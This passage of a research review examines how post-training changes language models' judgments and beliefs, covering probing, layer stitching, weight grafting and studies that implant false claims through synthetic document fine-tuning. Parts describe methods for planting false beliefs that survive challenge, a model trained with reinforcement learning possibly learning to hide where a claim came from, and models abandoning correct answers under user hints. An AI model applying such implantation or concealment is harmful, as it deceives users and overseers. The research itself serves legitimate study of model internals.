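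Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average is more reliable than the individual comparisons. When Laubrock repeated the test with two other prompts, the average fall over all three was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall every time. Most models gave nearly every text the same one-word answer, so someone who read only the answers might have missed the fall, which was in how much more strongly the models leaned towards "AI" for some texts than for others.

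For three of the base models, the developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and ended at −0.44, while Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there.

Labelled examples in the prompt corrected part of the models' general failure to recognise AI text, but not the part that post-training had added. With 16 examples, sensitivity clearly rose in 12 of 17 tests, for base and post-trained models alike. But the post-trained model was still worse in all five cases where Laubrock could compare the two versions. This suggests that post-training did more than give the models a wrong idea of what AI text looks like that a few examples could correct.

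Laubrock also trained probes on one version of each model and applied them to the other without refitting. At the positions of the text itself, these probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. At the last position, where the answer forms, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. One would expect this if post-training had left the representation of the text alone and changed how the model uses it to answer. Two things weaken this inference. Probes on the summaries and newspaper segments mostly had the maximum score, where a small loss can't show, so the evidence for an unchanged text representation comes mainly from the chats. And in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts, even refitted probes did worse at the last position after post-training, so some information there had become harder to read or had been lost.

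### Negated statements: better answers after post-training

The other main judgment is closer to the question of belief, and anyone can repeat it with public data. Models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. There were 748 pairs of a true and a false statement, for which the highest measurable d′ is 4.54. Probes trained on the negated statements reached that maximum in all six base models, but the answers often did not:

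| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus leaned more towards "True" for false statements than for true ones. Supervised fine-tuning fixed both models. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had neither problem. The Gemma base models gave little probability to either "True" or "False", so their scores are less certain.

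Laubrock concludes that the base models had already combined the geographical fact with the negation, and that some failed to use the result. The probes' perfect scores don't quite establish this. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city is outside the named country. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting a mismatch between city and country, whether or not the model had taken the "not" into account.

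A further test by Laubrock gives evidence for this worry. In the two base models, a probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", mostly ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked them correctly, with a d′ of +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus. The base models clearly knew where the cities were, but they may not have represented the negated sentences as true or false. If so, post-training taught them to combine the fact with the negation, both of which they already represented.

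### Which layers carried the change

Laubrock used stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, to find the layers behind both changes. If post-training had added a wrapper in the last layers, the hybrid's answer would depend on which checkpoint supplied its upper layers.

The lower layers determined the authorship results. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, at least as well as the base model. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first 6 layers with fine-tuned ones produced the whole decline, and replacing the fine-tuned model's first 16 layers with base ones removed it.

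The score of −0.50 is well below that of either parent, so a hybrid can have effects of its own. Laubrock also tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on plain factual statements, which both versions judged about equally well, and the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. This shows that stitching doesn't damage judgment in general. But this control is a weaker check on the authorship results, because scores there were close to chance and a small disturbance could reorder many texts.

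For the negated statements, the repair involved layers 9 to 16 of 32. It survived in the fine-tuned Apertus when the first 8 layers were replaced with the base model's, but most of it was lost when the first 12 were replaced, and all of it when the first 16 were. Putting the first 8 fine-tuned layers into the base model produced part of the repair, and putting in the first 12 produced all of it. Both changes therefore began well before the output, though at different depths.

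### Which positions carried the change

Laubrock then replaced the internal states at only some positions of the prompt. At layer 16, in the middle of Apertus and OLMo 2, exchanging the states at the text being judged made almost no difference to the authorship judgments. Exchanging the states after the text, at the question and the words that introduce the answer, transferred the whole difference. Fine-tuned Apertus went from −0.04 to 0.41 when given the base model's states at those later positions, and the base model went from 0.43 to −0.42 when given the fine-tuned model's states.

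This happens because later positions attend to the text at every layer, and by about layer 14 they seem to have collected the information used for the judgment. Replacing their states after that point therefore replaces the judgment, while replacing the states at the text's own positions comes too late to affect it. A patch at layer 16 shows where the difference between the checkpoints is at that depth, but not which earlier computation produced it.

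Patching in lower layers can reveal a change in how a model represents the text itself. In OLMo 2, exchanging the states at the text had no effect at any layer in either direction, so there was no sign of such a change for authorship. In Apertus, patching the fine-tuned model's states at the text into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the decline. The instruction before the text also carried part of the change in both models. Because that instruction already mentioned humans and AI, the task may have affected Apertus's states at the text, and the result doesn't establish a general change in how it encodes text.

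The models also differed on the negated statements. In all four that Laubrock traced, the states after the statement carried nearly all of the repair from about mid-depth. In earlier layers, inserting the post-trained model's states at the statement into the base model transferred at most 19% of the repair in Gemma 3 4B, 23% in Apertus and 45% in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 82% in OLMo 2, the model mentioned earlier. Despite the small figure for Gemma 3 4B, its repair depended on those states, even though they could not produce it alone. When Laubrock replaced them with the base model's states, the post-trained model's d′ dropped from 3.42 to 0.09.

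In these tests the question came before the statement, which might have affected how a model encoded the statement. Laubrock therefore moved the statement to the front, where its states can't contain anything about the question. In OLMo 2, transferring these states to the base model at layer 12 still produced 75% of the repair. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding without any training. In Apertus, the states at the statement did not repair the base model at any layer with this prompt. The repair appeared instead at the later positions that attend to the statement.

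### Training a readout on purpose

The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved while the other declined. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Because the search could have missed unusual wording and couldn't show which examples mattered, Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model in five ways.

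Every run used the same 20,000 conversations. Four of the five added about 2,000 judgments of German news articles, with labels that differed between runs. The table gives the d′ of the resulting authorship answers:

| Added judgments | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Author, correct labels | +4.28 | +2.18 | +1.39 | −0.58 |
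| Author, formal texts labelled "AI" | +0.11 | −0.35 | +0.32 | −0.29 |
| Author, random labels | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the article | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved judgments of newspaper segments and summaries, which other AI models had written, but made judgments of chats worse than chance. Practice at judging texts can't explain this, because runs with random labels or topic questions showed no comparable effects.

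AI-written news differs from human news in ways that don't carry over to chats. A probe for AI authorship, trained on news in the original base model, also ranked the chats backwards (d′ = −0.44). After training with correct labels, the models' answers to individual chats closely followed this probe's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Word-count classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well (0.32). Frozen probes at the text positions worked almost exactly as before.

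This is the most direct evidence for a change of readout, because Laubrock produced the change and controlled for the obvious alternatives. The answers came to depend on a signal already in the base model, even for texts where that signal was misleading. But the experiment doesn't explain why OLMo 2's original post-training had made it worse. The run with no added judgments didn't reproduce that decline, perhaps because the original training used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, while Laubrock trained only a small set of added weights.

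### Why undoing a change does not locate it

Swapping one part of a base model into the post-trained model can bring back an old answer even if post-training also changed other parts that the new answer depends on. Suppose a new behaviour depends on a signal that layer 5 writes and layer 20 reads, and that post-training raised the strength of both the writing and the reading from 0 to 1. The effect on the answer is the product of the two strengths, so restoring the old layer 5 gives 0 × 1 = 0, and restoring the old layer 20 gives 1 × 0 = 0. Either exchange removes the behaviour, so one researcher could locate it in layer 5 and another in layer 20.

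The reverse exchange, putting the new layer 5 into the base model, shows the mistake. The effect is 1 × 0 = 0, so this layer is necessary but not sufficient. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, add that later layers may be unable to overcome an older state, so locating a behaviour also requires showing that the new state produces it in the base model.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran both tests on three models with up to 8 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on 12 narrow tasks. They exchanged the vectors that a model stores for each token it has read, then let the other version of the model write the reply. The two tests together allow four conclusions:

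| | New vectors install the behaviour in the original model | New vectors do not install it |
|---|---|---|
| Old vectors remove it from the fine-tuned model | The stored vectors carry it (always replying in German) | It needs both the vectors and the new weights |
| Old vectors do not remove it | Vectors or new weights are each enough (step-by-step reasoning in Llama) | The new weights carry it while writing (extracting records as JSON) |

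Response habits and dispositions depended mostly on the stored vectors, while new abilities depended mostly on the weights in use as the model wrote. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the markers between turns. One disposition, agreeing with users' claims about geography, also depended on the vectors, but the exchange often had to include the reply's vectors as well as the prompt's. A change in whether a model contradicts someone can therefore build up as it writes. Loos and Eberle also found that fine-tuned models relied less on the stored vectors after stronger training, so the pattern may not hold for a finished assistant.

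By this standard, Laubrock's early layers pass both tests for the textbook summaries. For the chats, putting the first 8 base layers into the fine-tuned Apertus model removed most of the effect of fine-tuning, but producing the effect in the base model took 16 fine-tuned layers, and the first 8 were not enough. Du and colleagues' patches often worked only from the base model to the post-trained one, so they also establish less about location than patches that work both ways.

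Gupta and colleagues exchanged only the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier token. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is B", and compared checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions and in two model families. Without a hint, the models still answered correctly after the swap. So the training had changed how strongly the models drew on the hint but preserved their ability to find the right answer. In one family, swapping some random sets of layers had as large an effect, but these sets included a layer with an attention head important for following hints. New random sets without that layer had little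 effect.

### Late changes that depend on early ones

A change in the late layers need not be a self-contained wrapper, because it may work only with input that the altered early layers prepare. Yifan Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests this with all four combinations of old and new early and late layers. At the first token where the two models disagree, the test measures how far the new late layers shift the score towards the new model's choice:

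interaction = shift after the new early layers − shift after the old early layers

A late wrapper that works on any input would have an interaction near zero. OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics, came close on mathematical prompts, at 3.28 − 3.43 = −0.15. Five ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models did not, averaging 2.44 − 0.76 = 1.68, so about two thirds of the late layers' effect depended on changes in earlier layers.

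Training can produce the same answers through different internal changes. Zhou trained copies of two base models to give the same replies in the same formats. Some copies were given ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and others invented codes such as "::DAX::". The late layers of the copies trained on codes depended more on their own early layers, by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

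The late layers do affect an assistant's style. In *The Convergence Gap*, Yifan Zhou (2026) replaced the late feed-forward layers of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B with those of its base model. Judges preferred the intact model on 94.7% of the prompts that tested its style as an assistant. Accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 48.3% on a knowledge test and rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on a reasoning test. These results roughly match what the wrapper account predicts for style. However, the exchange covered about 40% of the network's depth, and Zhou had chosen Gemma because it showed the largest effects.

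### Two routes to a newly learnt fact

The knuckle question requires a model to recall a fact, unlike an authorship judgment, which needs only the text in the prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) studies where fine-tuned models retrieve new facts. Patching isn't ideal for this because it replaces an internal state, including everything earlier layers contributed to it. If a patched state produces a new fact, the patched layer may have retrieved the fact or merely passed it on. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly treats patching between models as a way to find where a signal takes effect, which may differ from where in the weights it originates.

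Nief and colleagues therefore exchanged weights, choosing for each token whether the base model's or the fine-tuned model's weights would process it. Later tokens could attend to the result as usual. They had fine-tuned four small models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights each, on facts about invented films with real actors. Typically, the models had to complete a sentence such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and were marked correct if the right co-star was among the five most probable next tokens.

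They found two routes to the fact. In the first, which they call enrichment, the model adds the fact to its internal state while it reads the actor's name, and later layers pass it on. In the second, recall, the model retrieves the fact at the last token before the answer. Using the fine-tuned weights only in these two places nearly restored full performance, while using them everywhere except there left the model performing about as poorly as the base model. One route could be enough, depending on the model and the sentence.

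To see what recall requires, Nief and colleagues trained another model on texts of the same form that didn't teach it the tested facts. This model already attended to the right positions. The facts themselves came mainly from the feed-forward parts of the final layers and from the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. A change in the final layers can therefore contain new factual knowledge, so the depth of a change in the network doesn't show whether it affects a belief or only an answer.

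The two routes also make a changed belief harder to find. A probe at the actor's name would miss a fact that the model retrieves only at the last token. Similarly, post-training could teach a model to recall that knuckle-cracking is harmless when someone asks directly, but not to represent that fact as it reads about a pianist's habit. The model might then leave the correction out of its letter to her. This is only a possibility, since Nief and colleagues tested direct completions, not advice or reasoning. They found much the same two routes when they overwrote existing knowledge by giving real films the wrong co-stars. Each route was weaker by itself when they used real Wikipedia articles about recent films.

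### What remains of the wrapper and rewiring accounts

In Laubrock's models, post-training changed early or middle layers, and restoring the base model's bottom layers could bring back its judgments even when all the layers above came from the post-trained model. These results don't fit a literal wrapper confined to the last layers. Chen and colleagues had shown that a correction to the output matrix can imitate much of post-training's effect on TruthfulQA scores, but real post-training worked differently in Laubrock's models.

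A looser version of the wrapper account, in which the content stays and only its use changes, better fits the authorship results in OLMo 2, the training experiment and the attention swaps by Gupta and colleagues. These changes affected whether the models judged correctly, sometimes for the worse, so they were more than the changes in style that the superficial alignment hypothesis might suggest.

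The strongest evidence for the rewiring account is OLMo 2's new encoding of negated sentences. The other models show smaller signs that their representation of the text changed. Even in OLMo 2's case, the model did not have to learn where any city was. For most of these judgments, a change of readout is the better description, if "readout" includes the early layers where later positions begin to use information from the text.

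It is uncertain how far this extends. The largest model had 12 billion weights, far fewer than leading assistants have. Laubrock traced the authorship change in only two models and the negation repair in four, two of which rarely answered "True" or "False" before post-training. Another test, on whether hotel reviews were genuine, did not clearly locate the change. Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests on the same texts because the newspaper material is confidential, the human summaries are under copyright, and Laubrock has not yet asked the students for permission to publish their messages.

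The evidence is thinnest for recalled facts. On plain statements about diverse facts, post-training changed most models' answers only slightly. The base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes (1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), so they left little unused information that a new readout could use. Popular misconceptions could be different, because a base model may represent a claim as false and still repeat it. Laubrock's statements were not chosen to test such claims, so they don't show whether an assistant that stops saying knuckle-cracking causes arthritis has changed its readout or learnt something new.

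## Training a model to hold a known false claim

Nobody knows exactly what a model learned about knuckle-cracking from ordinary post-training. Researchers can remove part of this uncertainty by training a model on a false claim they invented. If the claim then appears in the model's recipes, calculations and internal states, it came from that training.

Researchers can also test how much the false claim has affected the model's confidence in related claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained on texts about a new planet discovered in 2025, which might also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. An output wrapper that altered only the answers about the planet would not change the model's confidence about textbooks.

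The researchers know which false claim they taught the model, but they still have to test whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues point out that this requires the same methods as testing for any other belief, and raises the same concerns about role-play and context.

### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims by how badly they conflict with what the model already knew:

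| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour |
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed |

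The knowledge cutoff is the date a model's training data ends, so claims in the last grade don't contradict anything the model has read.

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). The full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including evidence for the claim and its consequences.

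The researchers compared three ways of implanting these worlds. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the one that worked best. In direct weight editing, researchers look for a layer that stores a fact and change its weights so that the model gives a different answer about the same subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. They used AlphaEdit, which needs short statements, so they broke each description into many of them.

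The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning, or document training for short. A language model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that support the false claim. The model under study, which is already an assistant, then learns to predict the text of these documents and of 40,000 ordinary web pages, mixed together. This counts as post-training because of when it happens, but it works like pretraining.

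Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", or how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents true statements.

### Using the claim in other tasks

A model that really believed 450°F was the normal baking temperature would use it without a reminder. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked it about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries and had it roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

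Another copy of Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. For the rough estimates, "Professional bakers always use 450F" would count as belief in the false claim and "Most cakes are baked at 350F" as belief in the true one. An answer that discussed an oven's energy consumption without giving a temperature would count as ambiguous, and the researchers excluded such answers. A high score on these questions therefore means that the model usually used the false version when it used either one, but not that the claim influenced every estimate it should have.

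Prompting and document training both passed these tests for most claims, but did worse on egregious claims when the model had a practical task to carry out. Direct editing mostly failed. Some document-trained claims also changed the model's answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the documents were all in English, the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

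When Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of on varied documents, the models were much less likely to use the claim in indirect tasks. They still answered direct questions about as well, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference.

These tests alone can't show that a model believes a claim. A model given the claim in its prompt can also work out the consequences without believing it.

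### Surviving a challenge

Slocum and colleagues next tested whether the model would maintain the claims when challenged. In one test, they used a system prompt to warn the model that recent fine-tuning had taught it something false, and to ask it to answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or defend the claim over four turns against Claude, which looked for contradictions.

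Document-trained models mostly kept their claims, while prompted models often gave them up. One false claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when they had rejected the amendment. After the warning, the document-trained model still reported that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model gave the correct result. Models told to pretend that a claim was true behaved much like the prompted ones and did well on direct questions but badly under scrutiny. Document training therefore did more than teach the models to pretend.

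The cake claim also persisted when the researchers implanted it in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering. In one transcript, the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice, considered both temperatures and settled on 450°F. Across six claims, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the models changed their position in at most 10% of cases. They may have held the claims firmly or, as Slocum and colleagues say, their reasoning training may never have taught them to question what they already took to be true.

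Models held egregious false claims less firmly. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On a fragmented account of belief, the model had two stores of information about gravity, and the task determined which one it used. When the researchers gave models the full true and false descriptions side by side, neither prompting nor document training reliably made them prefer the false one when the claim was egregious.

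Document-trained models also often abandoned the false claim when a simulated web search returned the true description. But the original model was about as easily persuaded by a search that returned the false description, so the test partly measures how much models defer to sources. This makes the result weaker evidence of shallow belief than it seems.

### Two probe tests with different verdicts

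For the internal measure, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements that put things in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. The probe read the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. They then applied it to questions about the implanted claims. The cake claim would pass only if the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Claims implanted by prompting and by training on documents both usually passed, except the most egregious ones.

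This shows that the model represents an implanted claim more like a true statement than a false one, but it may still represent the claim differently from real knowledge. To test this, the researchers used adversarial probing, which searches for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested whether it could classify statements about the remaining one.

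The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all five claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For those eight, the method found no direction that separated the implanted claim from real knowledge.

A small invented example shows how both verdicts can be correct. Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, truth and surprise. Real truths lie at (+1, 0), real falsehoods at (−1, 0) and the implanted cake claim at (+1, +1). An ordinary probe that has seen only real statements learns to read the truth coordinate, so it classifies the cake claim as true. An adversarial probe can instead compute

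score = truth − 2 × surprise

This gives +1 for real truths and −1 for both real falsehoods and the cake claim. The difference the probe found doesn't show that the model doubts the cake claim. People can be surprised that a banana is botanically a berry and still believe it.

Slocum and colleagues argue that a detectable claim is not necessarily a disbelieved one, because training can leave traces unrelated to truth, such as the choice of words in the documents. They included the 20 implanted true claims to rule out one such trace, since a probe that only detected claims from synthetic documents would have classified these as false too. Without this control, the probes identified more of the false claims.

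Training probably also left a trace that marked the implanted claim as surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the adversarial probe drew partly on features for what is normal or conventional. Models often revealed their implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. But the probe also drew on features for conspiracy theories and false statements about geography, so it may have partly detected doubt about the claim.

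### Which accounts the prompted claims separate

Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model's stored knowledge about cakes must have stayed the same. Yet the ordinary probe usually classified prompted claims as true and the correct answers as false, even though the model abandoned those claims when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false fine-tuning to the prompt, the probe's classifications also changed more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones. Like the direction that Lampinen and colleagues reversed with an "opposite day", the probe seems to track what counts as true in the current context.

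The three measures work better in combination. For a single implanted claim, one would roughly expect:

| What changed | Used in other tasks | Survives challenge | Ordinary probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to direct questions | No | Possibly | No |
| What is true for the current role or context | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model's belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Challenge alone can't rule out a wrapper, because a wrapper could survive it if training taught the model to insist on its answer. If the model also uses the claim in other tasks, that rules out a wrapper, at least one of limited complexity. Only challenge separates the last two rows. The table omits reweighting and a new readout because they would usually affect many claims at once, not only one about cakes.

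Suppose an ordinary probe classifies the arthritis claim as true before post-training and as false afterwards. A wrapper that acts after the probed layer can't explain this change, but a new persona or a change in how the model interprets the context still can.

### Training a model to accept claims in its prompt

The line between a context and a belief is less sharp than the table suggests, because training can make a model hold prompted claims more firmly. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents that treated many different false claims as true, put the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and trained the model to predict the document. They then tested the model on claims that had never appeared in training, such as that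 New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

An answer counted as a success if it used the claim as the model's own knowledge, without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model did almost as well as models trained on documents about the specific claim, except when the questions concerned events after the knowledge cutoff.

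The trained model did less well under pressure. A simulated user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. After both objections, the original model still held the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Ordinary document training made models more resistant than this. An extra stage of reinforcement learning raised the 47% to 55%, but it also penalised any mention of the tag, so the model may partly have learnt to hide where the claim came from.

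Training had changed how the model treats one part of its prompt. It had not stored the test claims in the weights, since those claims were new to the model. The resulting belief depends on context but holds up much better than an ordinary prompted claim, so beliefs can survive challenge to different degrees. The method also worked less well in a larger model with 27 billion weights. That model acted on about 90% of the claims in simple questions, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

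Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after the original model read the tag, the average count was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After training, it was 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones. For a document-trained model, the count was 0.006 on its own implanted claim but 0.324 on claims implanted in other models.

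The original model thus had the information that a prompted claim was false, whereas the probe used by Slocum and colleagues usually classified prompted claims as true. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and prompts. Both may even occur in the same model, since its internal state can lie on the "true" side of a probe while the model still has the information that the claim is false. That would explain why models abandon prompted claims so easily.

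A low count does not prove belief, however. In the trained model before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which claims would survive the objections. Training had also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may simply have become less sensitive to falsehoods there.

Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. The average was 34% across 25 models that each had ordinary document training on one false claim, and 12% for the model trained to accept claims in its prompt. Confidence in things that do exist hardly changed. Document training on a single false claim can therefore have the unintended effect of making a model more willing to accept unrelated inventions,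 at least in a model of this size.

### Later training can erode edited facts

Later training can weaken an implanted claim. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts directly in the weights of several models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated reasoning questions. This generally weakened the edits across 254 combinations of models and methods. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 gave the edited answers 93% of the time. This fell to 50% after fine-tuning a small set of added weights and to 24% after fine-tuning all the weights. For GPT-J, an older model with the same number of edits, the rate barely fell after full fine-tuning.

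The old answer did not always return. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. After the fine-tuning, the model answered "London". Cheng and colleagues suggest that models often fall back on a more common word of the same kind. A changed answer after post-training may therefore come from damage to what the model knew rather than from learning about the subject.

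Fine-tuning moved the models' internal states much further than editing had, and mostly in different directions. The edits that survived fine-tuning had produced larger internal changes than those that disappeared. In one test, fine-tuning only the edited layers cut the edits' success rate from 96% to 66%, but fine-tuning only the other layers also cut it to 72%. The edited answers evidently depended on more of the network than the edited layers.

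Cheng and colleagues did not test document training. Slocum and colleagues had found that AlphaEdit, one of the editing methods in both studies, implants only shallow claims, so claims from documents may well last longer. Later training may also erode facts from pretraining more slowly than it erodes edited claims, because those facts may have many more connections to the rest of what the model has learned.

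### How far this carries over to assistant training

Document training shows that fine-tuning can give a model something close to a new belief, so it can change more than the model's answers. The change to the weights can be very small. Slocum and colleagues got strong results even when they limited each weight matrix's update to a single pair of vectors, though this took ten passes through the documents.

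Ordinary assistant training is much less effective than document training at teaching a particular claim. Document training typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim, or 1 to 5 million tokens, before the model adopted it, and few developers would write that much about knuckle cracking. But the correction that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis should be easier to teach than a false claim about cakes, because the model has probably read it many times. Document training worked better when the original model assigned the implanted claim a higher probability, and this probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

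Assistant training data also rarely describes a coherent world. An example dialogue might say that cracking your knuckles is harmless, but it won't come with thousands of letters to pianists, medical leaflets and insurance estimates that assume this. In this way the data resembles the paraphrases, which taught the model to answer direct questions but helped much less with indirect tasks.

The format of the training data also matters. Slocum and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant recommended 450°F to people asking about baking. Training on the whole conversation implanted the claims as well as training on documents did. Training only on the assistant's replies, the standard practice, implanted them less well. Still, a different kind of conversation-only training can have effects beyond its own topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes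 models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

What a model learns from a text may also depend on the role it plays during training. Slocum and colleagues began each synthetic document with a warning that its contents were false. This weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but made little difference to the others. They also trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. When they tested it without that instruction, it did not hold the claim. They suggest that the model had learned the claim as part of the pretended role. Assistant training may similarly teach a model what an assistant says about knuckles but little about knuckles themselves.

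Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow, after pretraining but before the usual assistant training. Two models with identical assistant training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they read first. The paper concerns values rather than facts, but earlier documents might likewise affect whether training on the same dialogue about knuckles produces a narrow answer or a broad correction.

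## Changing who the model speaks as

When a model is trained on a dialogue in which the assistant says that cracking your knuckles is harmless, it can learn that fact, but it can also learn that the assistant is the kind of speaker who knows it. If pretraining has already taught the model to imitate well-informed speakers, post-training may only need to make one of them the default. The model would then also give better answers about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, even if no post-training dialogue mentioned mirrors.

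### Many speakers and one assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, into a general account of AI assistants. To continue a speech or a forum thread well, a base model has to predict what its author would write, so pretraining teaches the model to simulate many personas. Post-training selects and refines one of these, the assistant.

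The formal statement of the persona selection model treats training examples as evidence about who the assistant is. An example with prompt x and reply y raises the probability of personas that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) · P(persona)

The toy example of the typical writer and the medical expert shows how quickly this can work. The writer called the arthritis claim true 90% of the time and the expert 10%, and the model spoke as the writer 79% of the time. After one example in which the assistant calls the claim false, the writer's share is

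0.79 × 0.1 / (0.79 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.9) = 29%

The model now answers "true" 34% of the time, down from 73%. An example about mirrors would have changed the knuckle answer just as much if the two speakers disagreed as strongly about mirrors. Real training changes the weights in small steps and only roughly resembles this calculation. Marks and colleagues think the literal version, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

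In one of their examples, models trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century, although nobody had taught them this error. Training had made the models more likely to answer as a speaker from that period, who would have given 38 as the number of states. It presumably hadn't erased the information that there are now 50.

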